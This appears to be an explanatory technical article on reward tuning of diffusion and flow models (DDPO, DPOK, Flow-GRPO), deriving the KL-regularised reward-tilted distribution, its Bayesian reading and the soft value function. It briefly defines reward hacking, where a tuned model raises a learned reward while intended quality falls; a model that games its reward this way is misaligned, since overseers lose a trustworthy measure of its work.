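# Reward-tilted sampling from diffusion models, and the policy-optimisation methods DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO

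## How does a diffusion model make a sample, and what is there to adjust?

A diffusion model generates an image, or other data such as audio or a molecule, by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. Developers first train the model on a large collection of examples so that its output resembles them. They often then want something more specific, such as images that people prefer or that contain the right number of objects. Reward tuning is further training for that purpose. A reward function scores each finished image, and the training makes high-scoring images more likely, usually while keeping the model close to its pretrained state. The standard theoretical target is the *reward-tilted distribution*, which is the pretrained model's distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward. DDPO and DPOK, both from 2023, and Flow-GRPO, from 2025, tune the model by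 reinforcement learning, which involves generating samples and shifting probability towards the ones that scored well.

### Adding noise and removing it

The formulation on which DDPO and DPOK build comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins with a *forward process* that destroys an image. Write $x_0$ for the clean image and $x_T$ for the noise at the end. Each step shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

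$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Nothing in this process needs learning. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so a single formula gives $x_t$ directly from $x_0$: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$'s up to $t$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with a noise variance that rose from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.006, so about 0.6 per cent of the picture's amplitude survives in $x_T$.

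Generation runs the chain backwards. A neural network with weights $\theta$ takes the noisy image, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $c$, and supplies the centre of a Gaussian from which the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

To train the network, Ho and colleagues took a real image, added a known amount of noise $\epsilon$, and penalised the squared error of the network's guess $\epsilon_\theta$ at that noise. The guess fixes the mean:

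$$\mu_\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta\right).$$

The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is a fixed constant for each step. Ho and colleagues also tried learning it, but this made training unstable and the samples worse. To make an image, the sampler draws $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian, computes the mean, adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and repeats until it reaches $x_0$. The sequence $x_T, \ldots, x_0$ is the *denoising trajectory*. Large-scale features of the image appear early in the trajectory and fine details appear late.

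What reward tuning adjusts, then, is $\theta$, and through $\theta$ the place where each of these Gaussians is centred.

The probability of one step is easy to compute. Given two consecutive states, one call to the network yields $\mu_\theta$, and the log-probability is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The log-probability of a whole trajectory is the sum of such terms, plus a term for the starting noise. Infinitely many trajectories can end at the same finished image $x_0$, so the image's probability is an integral over all of them, $\int p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,dx_{1:T}$. Ho and colleagues had only a bound on this integral.

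### The score, and two kinds of sampler

The *score* of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$. At any noisy image, it gives the direction in which density rises fastest. Ho and Salimans (2022) note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a network that predicts noise is estimating the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, took the limit of infinitely many tiny steps. The forward process becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), $dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$, in which $f$ is a steady drift, $g$ the strength of the noise and $w$ a Brownian motion. Two different equations, both solved from $t=T$ down to $t=0$, carry noise back to data:

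$$\text{SDE:}\quad dx = \big[f - g^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt + g\,d\bar w$$

$$\text{ODE:}\quad dx = \big[f - \tfrac12 g^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt$$

The SDE adds fresh noise throughout sampling. The ordinary differential equation (ODE) adds none and uses half the score term. With an exact score, the distribution of $x_t$ is the same under both at every $t$, so the finished images have the same distribution. The trajectories still differ. A given $x_T$ always leads to the same image under the ODE but can lead to many under the SDE.

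The ODE's map from noise to image is deterministic and invertible, so Song and colleagues could compute the exact, otherwise intractable density of a finished image by tracking how the map stretches or squeezes volume. This density applies only to the ODE sampler, and computing it requires solving the whole equation for each image. Reinforcement learning evaluates probabilities repeatedly, so a stochastic sampler suits it much better, because the probabilities of its Gaussian steps take little computation.

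### Flow matching

Many newer image models learn the deterministic route directly. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, according to *ConceptAttention* (2025), are both rectified-flow models, a common form of *flow matching*. Time now runs from 0 to 1, so that $x_1$ is the starting noise, and a noisy image is a plain mixture of data and noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1.$$

Along this straight line the velocity is constant, $x_1 - x_0$, and the network $v_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict it by least squares. Lines from many different $x_0$ pass through the same point, so the best prediction is the average velocity of all the lines through $x_t$. Suppose the data consist of two points, −1 and +1, equally common. At $t=1$ the noise is independent of the data point, so the sampler heads for the midpoint, 0. As $t$ falls, the position makes one of the two points increasingly likely, and the sampler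 turns towards it.

*Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) proved that following this averaged velocity reproduces the distribution of the mixtures $x_t$ at every $t$, and hence the data distribution at $t=0$. The resulting paths can bend where straight lines would cross. The paper also showed that retraining the model on its own pairs of noise and output straightens the paths, so the model can make good images in very few steps.

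A step of size $\Delta$ is $x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t,t)$. This step is deterministic, so there is no Gaussian over $x_{t-\Delta}$ under which a training method could make a sampled step more or less likely. Flow-GRPO therefore replaces the ODE with an SDE that has the same distribution at each time.

Text-to-image models including DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted *classifier-free guidance* (*Generative Models*, 2026). The network predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by using $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. Ho and Salimans found that raising the weight $w$ improves the quality of individual samples but reduces their diversity.

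### Why imitation is not enough

Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to its training data, which is only loosely related to what a user wants. A model with better likelihood can even produce worse images. Ho and colleagues trained one model on the proper likelihood bound and another on a simplified loss that puts less weight on the nearly noise-free steps. The model trained on the proper bound had a slightly better likelihood (3.70 against 3.75 bits per dimension, where lower is better), but its images were far worse, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images. They found that more than half of the information needed to encode an image exactly described distortions that nobody can see.

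Other properties are hard to request in a prompt because training captions rarely mention them. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), who introduced DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that captions rarely give file size, so no prompt can reliably ask for an image that compresses well. A model can also fail when the prompt is clear. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before any reward tuning. Its accuracy was 63% on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, and 59% on rendering requested text.

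### What the rewards measure

The simplest reward is file size. Black and colleagues kept all images at 512 by 512 pixels, compressed them as JPEGs, and rewarded small files in one task and large files in another. File size is mainly a test case, since anyone can check whether the method worked.

The LAION aesthetic predictor scored images for beauty. It is a linear model on top of CLIP embeddings (numerical summaries of an image from a network trained on images and text), and it was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, so a model tuned on this predictor may also learn to make images look like paintings.

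Preference scores also come from human judgement, but they take the prompt into account. PickScore was trained on a large set of comparisons in which people chose between images made from the same prompt, and its single score reflects both how well an image matches the prompt and how good it looks. ImageReward is another learned preference score.

Rule-based checks score an image by calculation rather than taste. For counting, the GenEval reward in Flow-GRPO is $1 - |N_\text{gen} - N_\text{ref}|/N_\text{ref}$, where $N_\text{gen}$ is the number of objects an object detector finds in the image and $N_\text{ref}$ is the number requested. An image with three cups scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For prompts about colour or position, part of the reward is for the right count and the rest is for the right colour or position. For text, the reward is one minus the ratio of single-character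 edits needed to correct the writing to the length of the requested text, with a minimum of zero. A sign that reads "LIBARY" instead of "LIBRARY" needs one edit in seven letters, so it scores about 0.86.

All of these rewards are computed from the finished image. DDPO treats the reward as a black box, using only its value, so it doesn't need a gradient through the JPEG encoder or the object detector. Each reward is also a stand-in for what its designers cared about, and an image can score well for unrelated reasons. *Reward hacking* is when the measured reward rises while the intended quality falls.

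### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of distance from the pretrained model is the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio of two probabilities, with the average taken under the one named first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose that for the prompt "a pet" the pretrained model draws a dog half the time and a cat half the time, and the tuned model draws a dog 90% of the time and a cat 10% of the time. The divergence of the tuned model from the pretrained one is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence of the pretrained model from the tuned one is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats, so the order matters. If the tuned model draws only dogs, its divergence from the pretrained model is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but the reverse divergence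 is infinite because the pretrained model sometimes draws cats and the tuned one never does. Similarly, if the tuned model sometimes drew a horse and the pretrained model never could, the tuned model's divergence from the pretrained one would be infinite.

Lu (2026) states in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* that applying the same observation to two random objects cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Keeping only the last image of a trajectory is such an observation, so the divergence between two models' final images is at most the divergence between their trajectories. Two models can therefore produce very similar images through very different trajectories. For a single denoising step, if both models use Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma_t^2$, the divergence is $\lVert\mu_\theta - \mu_\text{pre}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$, where $\mu_\text{pre}$ is the pretrained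 model's mean.

### Learning from rewarded choices

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* assigns a probability to each action. For a diffusion model, an action is the choice of the next, cleaner image. In a simple example with one step and two actions, action A earns a reward of 11 and action B earns 10. The policy chooses A with probability $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which starts at one half. The learning algorithm observes an action's reward only after trying that action.

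The *policy gradient*, in its basic form known as REINFORCE, estimates the slope of the expected reward from such trials as $r \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$. This requires the derivative of the log-probability, but not of the reward. At the starting point, $\nabla_\theta \log\pi$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a trial of A gives an estimate of +5.5 and a trial of B gives −5. These average to the true slope, 0.25, but each is off by more than twenty times that amount. A trial of B also makes B more likely, even though A has the higher reward, because B's reward of 10 is positive.

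Subtracting a *baseline* from the reward removes the noise in this example. With a baseline of 10.5, the average reward, A's reward becomes +0.5 and B's becomes −0.5, so both trials give exactly 0.25. This adds no bias, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ averages to zero under the policy, and so does any constant multiplied by it. Reward minus baseline is called the *advantage*, which many methods also divide by a standard deviation. In real problems a baseline only reduces the noise, but nearly every method uses one for that reason.

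Generating images is expensive, so it pays to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, though, the samples come from an outdated policy. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe alongside its newer relatives, corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\text{new}(a)/\pi_\text{old}(a)$ and limits how much can be gained from moving it. For an advantage $\hat A$ and a small clip range $\delta$ it maximises

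$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,\hat A\big).$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, a sample of A, which has advantage +0.5, can raise A's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, where $\rho$ reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat and the gradient vanishes. A sample of B can lower B's probability to 0.4, where $\rho$ reaches 0.8, which gives the same policy. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient when a probability has moved the wrong way. If A's probability had dropped to 0.3, the unclipped term would be the smaller one, and the gradient would still push the probability back up.

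Clipping restrains updates only within a single round. In the next round, the learner collects new samples and computes the ratio relative to the policy from the previous round, so the starting policy no longer affects the calculation. Over enough rounds, the probability of A can get arbitrarily close to 1 and B can almost disappear, even though their rewards differ by only one point in eleven.

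## What is the reward-tilted distribution, and in what sense is sampling from it alignment?

When expected reward is the only objective, the optimal policy never chooses action B, so better optimisation would not make the policy choose it. Similarly, the optimal image generator would put all its probability on the highest-scoring image. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse* and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. People wouldn't want a generator that produces only one output, even if that output really were the best.

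The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the pretrained model. Write $x$ for a finished sample (the $x_0$ of the denoising trajectory) and $p$ for any distribution over finished samples. The problem is to find the $p$ that maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\text{pre}).$$

The KL weight $\beta > 0$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. A text-to-image model has a separate optimisation problem for each prompt, but the formulas below omit the prompt.

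### Solving for the best distribution

This problem has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_\text{pre}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_\text{pre}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\big].$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that nothing beats $p^*$, take any other distribution $p$ and work out its divergence from $p^*$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_\text{pre}(x)} - \frac{r(x)}{\beta} + \log Z\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\text{pre}) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[r]}{\beta} + \log Z.$$

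Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The second is zero when $p = p^*$ and negative otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only maximiser and the maximum is $\beta \log Z$. Mattar and Freedman (2026) state the result in this form for diffusion models in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*.

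By the same identity, a tuned model with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*) = 0.1$ nats has a $J$ that is $0.1\beta$ below the maximum. A real network may not be able to represent $p^*$. Maximising $J$ then selects the distribution with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ among those the network can represent.

The derivation requires $Z$ to be finite, which Lu states as an assumption. $Z$ is always finite if the reward has an upper limit, but may be infinite otherwise. For example, if $p_\text{pre}$ is a standard Gaussian and $r(x) = x^2$, then $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$ up to and including 2. The objective has no maximum for these values of $\beta$, because spreading the samples wider always increases the expected reward by more than it increases the divergence penalty.

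### What β does

Dividing the tilted probability of one sample by that of another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_\text{pre}(x_1)}{p_\text{pre}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

A reward advantage of exactly $\beta$ therefore makes a sample $e \approx 2.7$ times more likely, relative to the other, than it was before tuning. Suppose that for the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" the pretrained model makes photographs, watercolours and engravings, with these probabilities and rewards:

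| Image type | Pretrained | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 70% | 0 | 40.0% | 0.4% |
| Watercolour | 25% | 1 | 38.9% | 8.4% |
| Engraving | 5% | 2 | 21.1% | 91.2% |

With $\beta = 1$, the three weights are $0.70$, $0.25e \approx 0.68$ and $0.05e^2 \approx 0.37$. Dividing them by their sum, $Z \approx 1.75$, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 with a divergence of 0.25 nats, so the objective is 0.56. A model that drew only engravings would get the full reward of 2, but its divergence would be $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats and its objective about −1.00, much worse than the untuned model's 0.35.

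With $\beta = 0.25$, by contrast, the tilted distribution scores 1.27 and drawing only engravings scores 1.25. The optimum still includes some photographs and watercolours, but a training run that eliminated both would lose only 0.02. A small $\beta$ thus moves the target towards collapse, and also means that overshooting the target and collapsing completely lowers the score only slightly.

As $\beta$ grows without limit, the exponential factor approaches one everywhere and $p^*$ approaches $p_\text{pre}$. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, $p^*$ concentrates on the highest-reward samples the pretrained model can produce. Samples with equal rewards, including any tied for the highest, keep their pretrained proportions at every $\beta$, because the exponential in the ratio formula is then one.

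*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to find the $\beta$ at which two samples become equally likely. This $\beta$ is the reward gap divided by the gap in pretrained log-probability. In one of the paper's simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and pretrained log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The crossover should therefore be at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$, and the trained policy did switch from the more common answer to the higher-reward one between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. In the lighthouse example, engravings become more likely than photographs when $\beta$ falls below $2/\ln 14 \approx 0.76$.

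Adding a constant $k$ to every reward does not change the target. It raises $J$ by $k$ for every distribution, and the extra factor $e^{k/\beta}$ in the numerator of $p^*$ cancels with the same factor in $Z$. This holds even if the constant differs between prompts. Multiplying every reward by a constant does change the target, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) accordingly treats the ratio of penalty to reward scale, which it calls β, as the quantity that matters. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) writes its target for image generation as $p_\text{pre}(x)\,e^{r(x)}$ with no $\beta$, so the strength of the tilt depends on the units of the reward.

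No reward can add something that the pretrained model never produces, because if $p_\text{pre}(x) = 0$, the product with $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is also zero. For a diffusion model this is mostly a practical limit, since Gaussian noise gives nearly every image some tiny density. An image type with a pretrained probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of about $21\beta$ to become as common as all other images combined. Even with that advantage, a method that learns from its own samples would almost never generate such an image to learn from.

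### A one-dimensional example

Let the pretrained distribution be a standard Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, let the reward be $r(x) = x$, and set $\beta = 0.5$. The tilt multiplies the bell curve by $e^{2x}$, and completing the square gives

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{2x} = e^{2}\,e^{-(x-2)^2/2}.$$

Then $p^* = \mathcal{N}(2,1)$, the same curve moved two units to the right, and $Z = e^2$. The average reward is 2, and the divergence, half the squared distance between the two means, is also 2. The objective is therefore $2 - 0.5\times 2 = 1$, which equals $\beta\log Z$ as expected.

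Moving the curve to another mean $m$ gives $J = m - m^2/4$. At $m = 3$ this is 0.75, which is 0.25 below the maximum. That difference equals $\beta$ times the divergence of $\mathcal{N}(3,1)$ from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, in agreement with the identity. At $m = 4$ the objective is zero, the same as for the unchanged model.

Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 moves the optimum to $\mathcal{N}(4,1)$, which doubles the average reward but quadruples the divergence, from 2 nats to 8. Half of the tuned samples lie above 4, compared with about three in 100,000 from the pretrained model. A learned reward may have been trained without any such samples, so its scores for them could be badly wrong, which is one way reward hacking begins.

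Across all values of $\beta$ in this example, the average reward equals $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Korbak and colleagues mention a similar pattern in language-model experiments, where reward rose roughly as the square root of the divergence during training, and they say their theory does not yet explain it. The tilt gives this relation whenever the rewards of pretrained samples follow a bell curve. This is at best a partial explanation, because a model halfway through training need not be a tilted version of the original.

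### The argument for calling this alignment

In research on diffusion models, "alignment" usually refers to a model's outputs. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), uses the word for making those outputs match human intentions and preferences. Its examples of misalignment include pictures that omit details of the prompt and candidate drug molecules that bind poorly to their targets.

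Korbak and colleagues give the best argument that the tilted distribution is the right target for this purpose. They treat the pretrained model as a prior over which outputs are plausible, and the reward as evidence about which outputs people want. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives $p^*$. They wrote about language models, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the outputs being text.

To make this precise, they introduce a yes-or-no variable $O$, which can be read as "this output is acceptable", and let its probability be $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward must be zero or negative. For any reward with a maximum, subtracting the maximum achieves this without changing the target. Bayes' rule then gives

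$$p(x \mid O = 1) = \frac{p_\text{pre}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} = p^*(x).$$

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates a classical result: if you draw samples from the pretrained model and keep each one with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_\text{max})/\beta}$, the samples you keep follow $p^*$ exactly. For the lighthouse pictures at $\beta = 0.25$, this means keeping every engraving, one watercolour in 55 and one photograph in about 3,000. You keep about 5% of all draws, and with the small $\beta$ common in practice, the procedure discards too many samples to be usable.

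In some cases the Bayesian reading is literally true. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, then $p^*$ is the pretrained model conditioned on inoffensiveness. Lu gives the equivalent for diffusion models, where sampling from the tilted distribution with reward $\log p(y\mid x)$, for a label or observation $y$, is ordinary conditional generation. Preference scores and object counts are not log-probabilities of anything so definite, so each premise has to be justified separately for them.

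### Is the pretrained model a good prior?

A pretrained image model has learned useful information about what images look like, and the penalty is there mainly to preserve it. But the model was trained only to imitate the data, so it captures what people want much less well.

The tilted distribution inherits the prior's biases, and the reward corrects only those that it measures. By the ratio formula, images with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior. Suppose that 90% of the people in a model's pictures of "a surgeon" are men, and that the reward does not depend on sex. Then 90% of the people in the tilted model's pictures are also men, at any value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this in general and confirm it in a small experiment, in which a rarer but equally good answer stayed rare however weak they made the penalty. If the reward does differ slightly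 between men and women, perhaps because a preference model learned from portraits that were mostly of men, a small $\beta$ can magnify the difference enormously.

### Is the reward evidence of what people want?

Preference rewards have a clearer link to human judgement than file size or object counts do. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu and colleagues' survey describes. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ is

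$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_1)-r(x_2))}}.$$

Under this assumption, $e^{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}$ is the odds that a person chooses the first image over the second. At $\beta = 1$, the tilt therefore multiplies the pretrained model's odds of the first image over the second by the odds that a person prefers it. The comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt, but these constants drop out of $p^*$.

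A fitted reward is only an approximation, and Korbak and colleagues list several reasons to doubt it. Reward models fail badly on some inputs, and optimisation can find those inputs. Most of the studies Korbak and colleagues reviewed recruited annotators from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. Annotators also disagree with each other. In two well-known language-model projects, pairs of annotators agreed on 68% of comparisons in one and 72% in the other.

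Disagreement weakens the argument even when the reward model fits the data perfectly. If tastes differ and 70% of people prefer engravings, the other 30% are not mistaken. A single score per image reflects only that engravings win more often, so a strong tilt gives nearly everyone engravings. Liu and colleagues describe research on learning several sets of preferences instead of one, which complicates training and raises the problem of how to balance them.

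### How strong should the update be?

The Bayesian argument determines $\beta$ only when the reward is a true log-likelihood, in which case Bayes' rule requires $\beta = 1$. This makes the argument less persuasive for other rewards. For a Bradley–Terry reward, $\beta = 1$ has the natural meaning just described, but smaller values count the same evidence more than once. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the preference odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent judgements had all pointed the same way. A 70% preference, with odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1. An object-counting score has no probabilistic scale, so any $\beta$ is a choice about how much the developer cares about counting.

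Typical penalty coefficients tilt the distribution strongly. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value in reinforcement learning for language models. With that value, if two answers are equally likely under the original model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the penalty in Bayesian terms, where a weak penalty corresponds to treating the reward as nearly certain evidence and a strong one to making only a modest update.

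Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little guidance on such settings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more critical, arguing that maximising expected reward drives the collapse and that the KL term only counteracts it, so developers must tune $\beta$ carefully to avoid a degenerate result. That fits the lighthouse example, where $\beta = 1$ gave varied pictures and $\beta = 0.25$ gave nearly identical ones, with the same prior and reward.

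### Does Bayes' rule justify the target?

The mathematical result holds once the prior, the reward and $\beta$ are given. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was already known in *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. Korbak and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that KL-regularised training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the KL divergence term leads to collapse, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence from a target without using reinforcement learning work about as well as KL-regularised training.

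The Bayesian interpretation is a good reason to think about targets, but it does not determine which target is desirable. Any distribution $p$ whose support lies within that of the pretrained model $p_\text{pre}$ is a tilt for some reward, $r(x) = \beta\log\big(p(x)/p_\text{pre}(x)\big)$. Tuning a model to produce only blurred pictures is therefore also an exact Bayesian update, on evidence that people like blur. Whether the result is desirable depends on the prior, the reward and the strength of the update.

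Keeping the model close to the pretrained one does not always lead to Bayes' rule. GX-Chen and colleagues also solve the problem with the two distributions in the penalty swapped, using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\text{pre}\,\|\,p)$. The optimum is then $\beta\,p_\text{pre}(x)/(\Lambda - r(x))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This solution also stays close to the pretrained model in a reasonable sense, but it is not a Bayesian posterior. For the lighthouse pictures at $\beta = 1$, it gives 44% engravings, compared with 21% under the original penalty.

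Korbak and colleagues argue that the real advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. If a model is disappointing, the target may have been wrong, or training may have failed to reach a good one, and the remedies differ. Developers can also choose a target that isn't an exponential tilt. For a dialogue system that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest giving zero weight to every text with a swear word and leaving the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. An exponential tilt with finite rewards cannot guarantee this kind of exclusion. If 1% of a model's images are unacceptable and each has a reward of −5 while all others have zero, then at $\beta = 1$ about one tilted sample in 15,000 is still unacceptable.

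### Outputs and goals

"Alignment" also has a broader meaning. Korbak and colleagues connect their work to research on whether the objectives a machine-learning system pursues match human values. Sampling from $p^*$ does not answer that question. The objective $J$ depends only on how often each output appears, so two networks with quite different internal workings can both reach its maximum. Reaching it would not show whether either network had goals, or what those goals were.

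Each prompt has its own target, and training covers only some prompts. Success on those does not establish how the model will respond to unusual requests or to attempts to get around its training. Liu and colleagues' survey cites evidence that such attempts succeed and that safety training can be brittle, and it acknowledges a gap between present methods and robustly aligned systems. For reward-tuned diffusion models, "alignment" is therefore best understood to mean that, on the prompts tested, the model makes images that score well on a chosen reward while staying within a limited distance of the pretrained model.

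### The same objective in language models

Language-model developers use the same objective in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect comparisons between answers, fit a Bradley–Terry reward, and maximise that reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. The solution is the same tilted distribution, over texts instead of images. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same identity, $J = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, to analyse the training of reasoning language models. The doubts about the prior, the reward and $\beta$ therefore apply to language models too.

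Language models and diffusion models differ in how easily the divergence can be computed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. Developers can therefore compute $\log\big(p_\theta(x)/p_\text{pre}(x)\big)$ for any answer and average it to estimate the divergence. Anil and colleagues point out that for a diffusion model, only the individual denoising steps have probabilities that are easy to compute, so the penalty in $J$ is intractable.

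## What does the tilt require at each denoising step?

A reward function scores finished images, but most of an image's content is determined long before sampling ends. Early in a trajectory, $x_t$ is almost pure noise, and an aesthetic predictor or object detector would return a meaningless score for it. Sampling from the tilted distribution $p^*$ therefore requires a way to value a noisy state by the finished images it might become.

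### Adding noise to the target

The forward process turns a clean image $x_0$ into $x_t$ with a density $q(x_t\mid x_0)$ that has nothing to do with the reward. Applying it to $p^*$ gives the distribution of noisy states that an ideally tuned model should pass through:

$$p^*_t(x_t) = \int q(x_t\mid x_0)\,p^*(x_0)\,dx_0 = \frac{1}{Z}\int q(x_t\mid x_0)\,p_\text{pre}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,dx_0.$$

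By Bayes' rule, $q(x_t\mid x_0)\,p_\text{pre}(x_0)$ equals $p_t(x_t)\,p_\text{pre}(x_0\mid x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the pretrained model's own distribution of noisy states. The factor $p_t(x_t)$ does not depend on $x_0$ and comes out of the integral, as Lu shows:

$$p^*_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big].$$

The expectation runs over all the clean images that the pretrained model could still produce from $x_t$. The *soft value function* expresses it in units of reward:

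$$V_t(x_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big], \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p^*_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_t(x_t)\,e^{V_t(x_t)/\beta}.$$

The noisy target is thus also a reward tilt, with $V_t$ in place of the reward $r$. At $t=0$ the final sample is known, so $V_0 = r$. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula in continuous time and notes that the constant $Z$ is the same at every noise level.

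The value is called "soft" because of how it averages rewards. Suppose one noisy state always leads to an image with reward 1, while another leads to reward 0 or 2 with equal chances. Both have an average reward of 1, but the soft value of the second state is $\ln\big((1+e^2)/2\big)\approx 1.43$ at $\beta=1$ and 1.83 at $\beta=0.25$. $V_t$ lies between the average reward and the best reachable reward, and it approaches the best as $\beta$ shrinks. A value above the average is justified because the tilt also applies to the later steps, which makes the better outcome more likely.

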